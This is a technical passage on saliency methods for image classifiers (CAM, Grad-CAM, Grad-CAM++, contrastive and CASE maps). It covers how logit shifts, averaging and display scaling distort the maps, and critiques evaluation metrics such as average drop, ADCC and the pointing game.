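The original network's cat map is brightest at the ears, and the shifted network's cat map is brightest at the dog's snout. Once the software removes negative values and rescales, the shifted network's cat and dog maps are identical. Someone who saw them might conclude that this network can't tell a cat from a dog, although it classifies every photograph exactly as the original does. Each network's cat map correctly divides up that network's logit.

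The same problem affects tests that cover part of the picture and measure the change in a logit. If covering the ears turns off the ear detector, the cat logit falls from 5 to −1 in the original network but stays at 3 in the shifted one. In both networks, the probability of "cat" falls from 88% to about 2%, and the cat logit minus the dog logit falls from 2 to −4. This difference is a better measure than the probability when the probability is too close to zero to be useful.

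Several papers describe this freedom. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) adds an arbitrary function of the image to all the logits, which can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss, so plain gradient maps are affected too. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that raising a feature map's weight for every class brightens the CAM where that feature map is strong, and that lowering it can turn a positive weight negative and make a highlighted region vanish. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin designed to match the logit exactly, has the same weakness.

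The change can also be deliberate. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a network so that every logit depends strongly on the units at one corner of its last pooling layer. The probabilities stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map changes radically. A developer could use this to make a classifier look better in an audit.

### What training does to the shared vector

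If logit gradients could be almost anything, it is puzzling that they so often look sensible. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* raises this question and leaves it open. For the last layer, part of the answer follows from the usual training loss, softmax cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the labeled class's probability. Its gradient with respect to a logit is

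$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_c} = P_c - y_c$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels both sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Whenever plain gradient descent raises some classes' weights on a feature map, it therefore lowers others by the same total. The average weight stays wherever the random starting values put it. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights toward zero, shrinks this average further.

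An ordinary network should therefore have only a small shared vector in its last layer, and its maps should be less arbitrary than in the worst case. But the vector is small because of the starting values and the weight decay, not the labels. More training on the same loss would not correct a network that someone had shifted. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* notes that the trainable parameters of the original and altered networks would change in the same way.

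One remedy is to train the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each logit then goes through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-S_c})$, so a class's probability no longer depends on the other logits. With logits of 5 and 3, the small network would give "cat" 99.3% and "dog" 95.3%. With the shifted logits of 3 and 1, it would give 95.3% and 73.1%. Because the two networks now give different probabilities, one can fit the labels better than the other, and training constrains the shared vector.

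*Beyond Softmax* similarly adds a branch with sigmoid outputs and uses only positive scores to weight the feature maps. Separate yes-or-no answers also suit a photograph of a cat and a dog, since both answers can be yes. However, ImageNet gives each training photograph a single label, so a photograph labeled "cat" would count as an example of "not dog" even if it also showed a dog. And a map from the retrained layer explains the retrained classifier, which may differ from the softmax classifier someone wanted to understand.

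### Why "cat" rather than "dog"

For an existing softmax classifier, it is possible to change the question instead, from "why cat" to "why cat rather than dog". In a CAM network, a contrastive explanation of this kind subtracts one map from the other, and the shared vector cancels:

$$\sum_k \big[(w^{\text{cat}}_k+u_k)-(w^{\text{dog}}_k+u_k)\big]A^k_{ij} = \sum_k \big(w^{\text{cat}}_k-w^{\text{dog}}_k\big)A^k_{ij}$$

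The last column of the table is the same for both networks, and its average, 2, is the difference between the two logits. The question "why cat rather than dog" therefore has the same answer for both networks, although "why cat" does not. The software has to subtract the dog map from the cat map before it removes negative values or rescales. If it removed the negative values first, the top-left cell would be 16 for the original network and 0 for the shifted one.

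After the subtraction, the ears count for 16 in both networks, even though they raise the cat logit in the original and lower the dog logit in the shifted network. A contrastive map can show that the ears favored "cat" over "dog", but neither the map nor the probabilities can show which logit the ears changed.

With 1,000 classes, someone also has to decide what to subtract. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three choices. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. Their own method, weighted contrast, subtracts every rival's map in proportion to its probability among the rivals:

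$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{S_k}}$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for class $t$, with its negative values kept. If the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "airliner", the method subtracts 88% of the dog map and 12% of the airliner map from the cat map. These weights sum to one, so if a shared vector has added the same map to every class, that map cancels.

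In practice nobody has to compute 1,000 maps. Raising the target's logit raises its probability at a rate of $P_t(1-P_t)$, and raising a rival's logit lowers it at a rate of $P_tP_s$. Since $P_s = (1-P_t)\,\alpha_s$, a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability is

$$P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\phi^t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s\Big)$$

This is the weighted contrast multiplied by a constant, which disappears when the software rescales the map. The Keras example removes the softmax in one line before drawing the maps. Without that line, the same code would produce the positive part of the contrastive maps. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes an extreme case in which an input raises every logit at the same rate. The gradient of the logit can then be arbitrarily large, while the gradient of the probability is zero.

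Wang and Wang's leading example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The classifier gave a probability of 73.1% to "northern fulmar", a similar seabird, and 22.1% to the correct class. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. They then blurred the pixels with negative values on each method's albatross map, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 1.3% with ordinary Grad-CAM and rose to 83.5% with the contrastive map.

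They repeated the test on five datasets of similar-looking birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%, and measured each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. On the birds, the second class began with an average share of 29.0%. Keeping only the regions marked as favoring it raised its share to 40.6% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 77.6% with the contrastive version. Keeping only the regions marked as counting against it should have lowered its share. The share fell to 13.7% with the contrastive version but rose to 41.8% with ordinary Grad-CAM.

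Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this work on the birds and got similar numbers. Keeping the favorable regions raised the second class from 28.8% to 46.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 75.9% with the contrastive version. They also found an error in one of the original equations. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, perhaps because the original paper used a different drawing procedure that it didn't describe.

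Their main criticism is that the result is unsurprising. The test measures changes in probability, and the contrastive map explains the probability, so it ought to do better than a map of the logit. This is fair, but the size of the gap still shows how poorly an ordinary Grad-CAM map can indicate what separates two close candidates.

A contrastive map adds little when one class dominates. On images whose second class had a probability below 10%, Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that favored the top class. The top class then had a probability of 98.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 97.9% with the contrastive version. The photograph of the chow and the Egyptian cat, with odds of 1.26 to 1, is much closer to the cases where the two kinds of map differ.

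Mean contrast gave almost the same picture as ordinary Grad-CAM, both in Wang and Wang's work and in the reproduction. That can happen only if the average map of the other classes is close to zero, which fits the idea that ordinary training leaves only a small shared vector. In such a network, a map for "why cat" is roughly a map for "why cat rather than the average class". Max contrast has a different weakness, which is that the maps for the two leading classes are exact negatives of each other and the third class has no influence on either. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the first and third candidates, and only weighted contrast showed that it supported the third more.

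Wang and Wang found that maps of the logit localize the object better, while maps of the probability concentrate on the differences between classes, so they don't recommend contrastive maps for every purpose. If two candidate bird species share most of their parts, a contrastive map may leave most of the bird dark, which would lower its score on a localization test.

### Removing what similar classes share

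Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, propose another way to make the maps of competing classes differ. Their method first looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of images. It averages the gradients of three such classes into a vector $r$, then removes from the target's gradient $g$ whatever points in that direction, which leaves $g'$:

$$g' = g - \left(\frac{g\cdot r}{r\cdot r+\epsilon}\right) r$$

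The dots denote dot products, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method multiplies the remaining gradient by the feature maps, adds up the channels and removes negative values.

This operation is a projection, which differs from subtracting one class's map from another's. In the original small network, with "dog" as the only rival, the weights are (2, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Their dot product is −1, so the projection gives (2, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 0), and the cat map highlights only the ears. In the shifted network, the weights are (0, 1) for "cat" and (−2, 3) for "dog", and the projection gives about (0.46, 0.31). The cat map now highlights the snout too, at up to half the brightness of the ears. CASE therefore still depends on the shared vector, and two classifiers with identical predictions can have different CASE maps.

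The projection could also leave almost nothing if the target's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as its rivals'. In all 4,774 maps that Williamson and colleagues checked, the remaining gradient was at least a millionth of its original size. That threshold is so low that a gradient could shrink by 99.9% and still pass.

They tested whether maps depend on the class by computing one map for the network's top class and one for its second class, then measuring the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. They applied this test to CASE and five relatives of CAM on four architectures: ConvNeXt-Large, DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 images and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if a statistical test showed a median overlap below 50%. The results on ImageNet were as follows.

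| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Only CASE passed on all four. The second dataset was CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. Williamson and colleagues report results on it for DenseNet-201, which they retrained from five random starting points. Every method passed each time. Varying the number of rivals in CASE from one to ten made little difference to the overlap.

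Passing is a modest achievement, though, because a method with a median overlap of 45% could pass while its maps still shared much of their brightest area. By comparison, two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%.

The results also depend on the choice of layer. Every method passed on DenseNet when the maps came from its final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average. When Williamson and colleagues repeated the test on the normalization layer just before the final pooling, where about 1,050 channels were typically active, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed. This second layer is closer to the class scores, so Grad-CAM's good result at the first may reflect the few channels it drew on more than the classifier's decision.

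More distinct maps were not more faithful. When Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels in each map, the predicted class's score on ResNet fell by an average of 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM. The two methods did not differ significantly on any architecture. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM had both failed the overlap test, but removing their top pixels lowered the score more than removing CASE's.

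Overlap need not be an error. If a photograph shows one dog and the top two classes are similar breeds, the same muzzle and coat may raise both logits, and faithful maps of the two logits would then highlight the same pixels. Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for a terrier and a poodle to differ less than those for an airplane and a barbell, but their test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair, and the top two classes for an ImageNet photograph are often similar. CASE also has a built-in advantage, because its formula removes what similar classes share.

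A high overlap is more suspicious when the two classes belong to different animals in different parts of the picture, although a sofa or a food bowl might still support both. One could test this by covering the shared region and comparing the probabilities of the two classes with those of all the others. If "chow" and "Egyptian cat" both become less probable relative to the other classes, the region supported both, and the overlap is correct.

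### Four questions about one picture

Much of the disagreement over these maps comes from not stating which question a map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions in two ways. A question can be pointwise, about one prediction alone, or contrastive, about one prediction rather than another. It can also concern a single class or a group of classes.

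| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Questions can also be mixed, such as why the image is classified as a husky and not any other dog. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A map that highlights the fur could therefore be a correct explanation for the first distinction but not the second.

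Someone looking at the Keras photograph probably wants to know why the network identified a dog, or why it scored the dog higher than the cat. The map for "chow" concerns only the logit for that breed, which may depend on details that have little to do with either question. This may be part of the reason the map matches the whole dog poorly.

Elisha and colleagues also propose a test for each kind of question. To test a map that contrasts two classes, they black out the regions that favor the second class over the first, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and record how far the first class leads the second. All their tests use probabilities, so two classifiers with identical predictions would give the same map the same score.

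Elisha and colleagues ran these tests on four networks and three datasets. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.64 for one class against another and 4.52 for one class against the rest of its group. A version of Grad-CAM scored 42.58 for a whole group alone. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, did better on all three, with 25.07, 5.38 and 46.17. They conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

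It is reasonable to compare methods on the same question, but not scores across questions, because each test has its own formula. The test for a whole group averages the drop in probability over the group's classes. Those probabilities sum to at most 100%, so in a group of five or more classes the average drop can't exceed 20%. The published 42.58 must therefore be on a different scale. A higher number for "why dog" than for "why husky and not another dog" doesn't show that the first question is easier.

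## Several dogs in one photograph

In a photograph of three dogs, the class to explain is clear, but a saliency map for "dog" may still highlight only one of them. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem with Grad-CAM and proposes an alternative method, also called Grad-CAM++. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM misses some of the dogs entirely, and in another it covers only part of them. Its maps of single objects also leave out part of a snake's body and part of a bird's legs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute these gaps to the step in which Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all positions.

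These examples compare a map with a photograph, so they are evidence of poor localization. The maps are also unfaithful to the classifier only if the parts missing from them raised its score. A dog can disappear from a map because of averaging, but it can also disappear after the calculation, when the software scales the map for display.

### How averaging can lose a dog

Averaging matters only where the gradient differs between cells, as in VGG-16. Suppose such a network has a 4 × 4 grid and is given a photograph of two dogs, one facing the camera and one in profile. A face detector has a value of 4 in the first dog's cell, a profile detector has a value of 4 in the second dog's cell, and both are zero elsewhere. If the gradient of the dog logit is 1 for each detector in its dog's cell, HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient by activation in each cell, gets a value of 4 for each dog and would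 draw them equally bright.

Grad-CAM also averages in the gradients from the empty cells. Suppose the face detector has a gradient of 1 in eight of the 16 cells, because a face in any of them would raise the logit, while the profile detector has a gradient of 1 in its dog's cell and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are then 8/16 = 0.5 and 1/16 = 0.0625, and the dogs get values of 2 and 0.25. The first dog is eight times as bright as the second only because of the gradients in cells that contain no dog. If the profile detector also had negative gradients totaling −1 in other cells, its average would be zero and the second dog would disappear from the map.

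Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe the same problem in medical scans, where a small lesion produces gradients in a narrow region and averaging dilutes them. They point out that plain averaging gives every location in a feature map the same weight. They also prove that a single spatial pattern estimated from the true gradients always approximates those gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's weights do, and that the two are equally good only when the pattern is flat.

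The pattern is exactly uniform across the last layer of networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNet and DenseNet, so averaging is not the reason if a dog is missing from such a network's last-layer map.

### How scaling can hide a dog

Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and has a 2 × 2 grid and one dog detector of weight 2. The detector's value is 10 at a near dog, 2 at a far dog and 0 in the other two cells, which gives CAM values of 20 and 4 at the dogs. Pooling averages over the four cells, so the near dog adds 20/4 = 5 to the logit and the far dog adds 4/4 = 1, and the map shows both contributions correctly.

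The software then divides by the maximum, and the dogs' values become 1 and 0.2. On the usual blue-to-red scale, 0.2 is a blue that most people would take for background. If someone cropped out the near dog and the detector still had a value of 2 at the far one, the far dog would turn bright red, though its CAM value had not changed.

Software that draws boxes from a saliency map can miss the far dog. In their localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum value and drew one box around the largest connected region. The far dog's pixels would pass that threshold, but the dog would get no box.

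Some programs subtract the map's minimum before dividing. Suppose one of the empty cells now contains a cat that counts against "dog", with a value of −20. The four values 20, 4, 0 and −20 become 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. This brightens both the far dog and the empty ground beside it. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that many maps contain such low outliers, and that ignoring negative values and dividing by the maximum separated objects from the background better. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative values before this step, so the problem mostly affects plain CAM.

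In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) identify three faults of CAM: reliance on the maximum, negative weights on detectors that respond inside the object, and a tendency of average pooling to give large weights to detectors that respond in small areas. The large weights could explain why maps of single animals often favor the face. Suppose that on a 16-cell grid a head detector has a value of 8 in one cell and a fur detector has a value of 8 in eight cells. Their averages are 0.5 and 4. For each to add 2 to the logit, their weights must be 4 and 0.5, which gives the head's cell a CAM value of 32 and each fur cell a value of 4. The head and the fur contribute equally to the logit, but after scaling, the head's cell has a value of 1 and each fur cell has a value of 0.125.

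The map is correct about each single cell, since the fur's contribution was spread over eight of them, but it misleads a viewer who judges by color and doesn't add up the area. For localization, this effect is a fault. *LID 2020* (2020), which reports on a contest on learning from imperfect data, describes how the three problems together confine the predicted location to a small part of the object. Bae and colleagues' remedies included setting the threshold from a percentile of the map's values, so that one extreme cell matters less. Their team took first place in one track of the contest and second in another.

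One can tell averaging from scaling by looking at the values before scaling and then covering each dog in turn. In the example with a face and a profile, gradient times activation attributes the same amount of the logit to each dog, so covering either should lower the logit by a similar amount, and the map's ratio of eight to one is wrong. In the example with a near and a far dog, covering the near dog would lower the logit by 5 and covering the far dog would lower it by 1, which matches the map.

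### Deriving the Grad-CAM++ weights

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with a weighted one. Each cell gets its own coefficient $\alpha$, and only positive gradients count:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $Y^c$ is the score to explain, which may be the logit or a smooth function of it. If every coefficient were $1/Z$ and no gradient were negative, the result would be the Grad-CAM weight.

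To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of the feature maps, as in CAM:

$$Y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

They substitute the new weights into this equation, drop the ReLU, and differentiate with respect to a single cell while treating the coefficients as constants. Write $T$ for the sum of all the values in the feature map, and leave out the labels $k$ and $c$. The product rule gives

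$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b}\alpha_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ab}} + T\,\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2}$$

Differentiating again with respect to the same cell gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} = 2\,\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + T\,\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^3}$$

which they solve for the coefficient:

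$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2}{2\,\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2 + T\,\partial^3 Y/\partial A_{ij}^3}$$

A logit would be useless here, because a network built from ReLUs is linear in small neighborhoods and its second and third derivatives are zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take the exponential of the logit, $Y = e^S$. If $g$ is the gradient of the logit at the cell, the second derivative is $e^S g^2$ and the third is $e^S g^3$. The exponentials cancel:

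$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + T g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + T g}$$

If $g$ is zero, the software sets the coefficient to zero. The whole calculation still needs only one backward pass.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, find several faults in this derivation. It treats the coefficients as constants, but they depend on the feature maps. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held fixed, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$. The starting assumption also supplies only one equation per class for a very large number of unknown coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy it. Finally, the exponential is an arbitrary choice, since $Y = e^{\lambda S}$ would serve as well for any positive $\lambda$ and would make the denominator $2 + \lambda T g$.

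They also found the formula unstable. Over 10,000 photographs, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. This may matter less than it appears to. Feature maps have no negative values after a ReLU, so the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and there a second ReLU, in the weight formula, multiplies the coefficient by zero. Where the gradient is positive, the coefficient lies between 0 and 1/2.

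Grad-CAM++ may still be a good method, but its formula is a rule of thumb that has to be judged by its results. The derivation also doesn't deal with separate objects. In the example of the face and the profile, every positive gradient is 1 and both feature maps have a total of 4, so every coefficient that contributes to the weights is $1/(2+4) = 1/6$. The weights are 8/6 and 1/6, and the first dog is still eight times as bright as the second. Grad-CAM++ helps only in the version of the example with negative gradients, where it raises the second dog's brightness from zero to an eighth of the first's.

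### What the new weights do after average pooling

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell. Multiplying it by the feature map's total gives the weight times the average, which is the contribution of that detector to the logit. Call it $c_k$. Adding up the $Z$ equal terms, and leaving out the factor $e^S$ that scaling removes, gives the Grad-CAM++ weight:

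$$w^{++}_k = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)}{2 + c_k}$$

Any detector with a negative weight drops out, and the more a detector contributed, the more the formula reduces its weight.

Both effects can brighten a weaker dog. Suppose a face detector has a value of 12 at a near dog, and a tail detector has a value of 4 at a far dog. The far dog also has pointed ears, which give a cat-ear detector a value of 4 in the same cell. On a 2 × 2 grid, the face, tail and cat-ear detectors have averages of 3, 1 and 1. With weights of 2, 2 and −1, they contribute 6, 2 and −1 to the dog logit. Their Grad-CAM++ weights are 2/8 = 0.25, 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.

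| Method | Near dog | Far dog | Far dog after scaling | Average over four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 24 | 4 | 0.17 | 7 |
| CAM with positive weights only | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.25 |

Grad-CAM++ makes the far dog much easier to see, at two thirds of the near dog's brightness instead of the one sixth it has in CAM. But one sixth is the correct ratio, because the near dog added 6 to the logit and the far dog, after subtracting the effect of its ears, added 1. The CAM values average to 7, which is the logit without its bias, as they must in this kind of network. The Grad-CAM++ values average to 1.25, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the classifier.

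### Positive gradients do most of the work

The example exaggerates the reduction of strong detectors, because only three detectors share the whole logit. In a real network hundreds share it, so each contribution tends to be small compared with the 2 in the denominator. When Lerma and Lucas measured this on VGG-16, most values of $Tg$ for one sample photograph lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which puts the coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.53. The other images showed the same pattern. A nearly constant coefficient disappears in scaling, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

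They then compared three methods, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM with positive gradients and Grad-CAM++, on 4,219 photographs that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 50%. They multiplied each photograph by its map, so that dark regions of the map blacked out those parts of the picture, and compared the probabilities the network then gave the class. The probability was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. The ratio was only 1.06 against Grad-CAM with positive gradients. When they computed the maps from probabilities instead of logits, the two ratios were 1.27 and 1.01.

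So on average most of the improvement comes from ignoring negative gradients. The ratio for a single photograph could be further from 1, especially for maps computed from logits, where one standard deviation was a factor of about 1.5. Lerma and Lucas also found programs that ignore negative gradients but label the result Grad-CAM, so two people who report Grad-CAM maps of the same dogs may have used different methods.

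*Beyond Softmax* independently supports the importance of the sign. Setting negative weights to zero generally improved localization for both CAM and Grad-CAM, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. However, this is evidence about coverage, not faithfulness. In the example above, the cat-like ears lowered the dog logit, and a map that omits this effect is less faithful.

### The published results for Grad-CAM++

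Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested faithfulness by multiplying each photograph by its map, running the classifier again, and calculating three scores. Average drop is the average percentage by which the probability of the class falls, counting any rise as zero. If the probability of "tiger" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. The confidence-increase score is the percentage of photographs for which the probability rises. The win rate is the percentage for which Grad-CAM++ causes the smaller fall. They used the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which contain several objects, and a VGG-16 adapted to that dataset. The last column of the table below shows their results when Grad-CAM++ keeps the negative gradients.

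| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++ with all gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 28.54% | 19.53% | 32.43% |
| Confidence increase (higher is better) | 21.43% | 18.96% | 19.12% |
| Win rate against Grad-CAM | – | 61.47% | 26.09% |

Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop but did worse on confidence increase, and the same was true on VOC with ResNet-50. On ImageNet with VGG-16, it did better on all three scores. The last column fits Lerma and Lucas's account, since the method falls behind Grad-CAM when it uses all gradients. However, the column may overstate the support for it, because the unstable coefficients belong to the negative gradients, and this version includes them in the map.

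None of these scores measures how many of the dogs a map highlights. A localization test on VOC 2012 comes closer, because it compares the map with all the boxes for a class. Its score is the highlighted area inside the boxes divided by the sum of the boxes' area and the highlighted area outside them. With the scaled map thresholded at 0.25, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.28. At 0.5, they scored 0.28 and 0.16.

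When any pixel above zero counted as highlighted, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.33. This suggests that Grad-CAM usually gave the regions it seemed to miss some positive value, but too little to pass a threshold set relative to the peak. Scaling would then explain much of the original complaint. The scores are averages over a whole dataset, though, so we can't tell from them whether this happened with any particular dog.

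Chattopadhyay and colleagues also asked 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning to compare Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps for 250 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw the class name and picked the map that best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided among the three answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. The researchers treat this as a measure of trust in the classifier. But people asked which map best describes an object will favor the one that covers more of it, regardless of what the classifier used, so the result measures how plausible the maps look to people.

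### Why a nearly blank mask wins on average drop

Average drop is a flawed measure because revealing more of the photograph rarely lowers the probability. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0, so the masked photograph is almost identical to the original. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The results for VGG-16 include complexity, which measures how much of the picture the map highlights, and ADCC, a combined score where higher is better.

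| Method | Average drop | Confidence increase | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM beats every real method on the first two scores. Grad-CAM++ highlights more of the picture than Grad-CAM, so some of its advantage in average drop may come from hiding less of it.

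ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus average drop. Coherency is high if masking the photograph with its map and computing the map again gives the same map. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any part is close to zero, which is why Fake-CAM scores badly. On ADCC, Grad-CAM++ still clearly beats Grad-CAM with VGG-16, but the two methods are within one point of each other on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Grad-CAM is ahead by about three points on two ResNeXt networks.

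Poppi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which depend on how a map ranks the pixels, not on how much of the image it highlights. Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on both tests in all six networks. So its maps are wider but also rank the pixels better, at least on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found another trivial map that gets a high ADCC score. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It scores well because half brightness is enough for the network to recognize the object, and the map's complexity is only about one half. They replaced ADCC's average drop term with ROAD, which compares removing the least important pixels with removing the most important ones, and called the result ARCC. To check the scores, they placed geometric shapes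 on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books, so they knew where the evidence was. ARCC agreed most with the correct maps and average drop agreed least.

In their comparison of ROAD and ARCC, raising every value of a map to the power of 1/8 left its ROAD score at 0.71, because the order of the pixels had not changed. The ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The same operation would raise the far dog's value from 0.2 to about 0.82, so a faint dog can become bright without changing the score on a test based only on pixel order.

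A metric that penalizes highlighted area can favor an incomplete map when a photograph contains several dogs. If three dogs all raised the classifier's dog score, a faithful map has to highlight all three, which increases its complexity penalty. A map that highlighted only one of them would have a smaller penalty and rate better overall, unless it lost more on the other parts of the metric.

### One hit on one dog

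The pointing game uses only a map's highest point, so it needs no scaling or threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to test whether maps could locate a named category in a crowded scene. They counted a hit if the highest point lay on or within 15 pixels of any labeled object of that category, then averaged the hit rate over categories. They note that the game doesn't require a map to highlight the full extent of an object.

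Pointing at the center of every photograph scores 69.5% on VOC 2007, because many of its objects are large and central. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a harder subset, in which the target category covers less than a quarter of the photograph and another category is present. Pointing at the center scores 42.6% on that subset and 27.7% on COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes.

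Grad-CAM scored 70.58% in the version of the pointing game that also credits rejecting absent classes, while Zhang and colleagues' method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, scored 60.30%. In the original game on COCO, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 53.8% with the same kind of network. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that this method tends to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes, which Grad-CAM typically does not, so part of the ten-point gap probably comes from rejecting absent classes rather than from finding objects.

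Neither version is a good test of the charge in *Grad-CAM++*, because a hit on one dog counts as complete success. A map with a single spot on one of five dogs scores the same as a map that covers all five. The game also gets easier as dogs are added. If each dog fills 8% of the photograph, a random point hits a dog 8% of the time when there is one dog and 40% of the time when there are five that don't overlap. A better test would record the share of the dogs that each map highlights, or compare each dog's brightness on the map with how much covering that dog lowers the logit.

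Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VOC 2012 and found that pointing and covering measures ranked them differently. Grad-CAM++ overlapped the labeled boxes more (42.75% against 37.75%) but did slightly worse in the pointing game (88.22% against 89.01%). A smaller share of its brightness also fell inside the boxes (64.5% against 71.2%), because its maps covered more of the background as well as more of the object. The boxes filled 44% of the picture on average, which favors a diffuse map on the overlap measure.

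### Every dog, or only the dogs that raised the score

Whether a missing dog counts against a map depends on the map's purpose. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe and colleagues (2020) discuss locating objects without training on bounding boxes. They take the goal to be finding the object's full extent, so a map that concentrates on the most discriminative parts falls short. Someone auditing a classifier instead wants a map that stays dark wherever the classifier used nothing.

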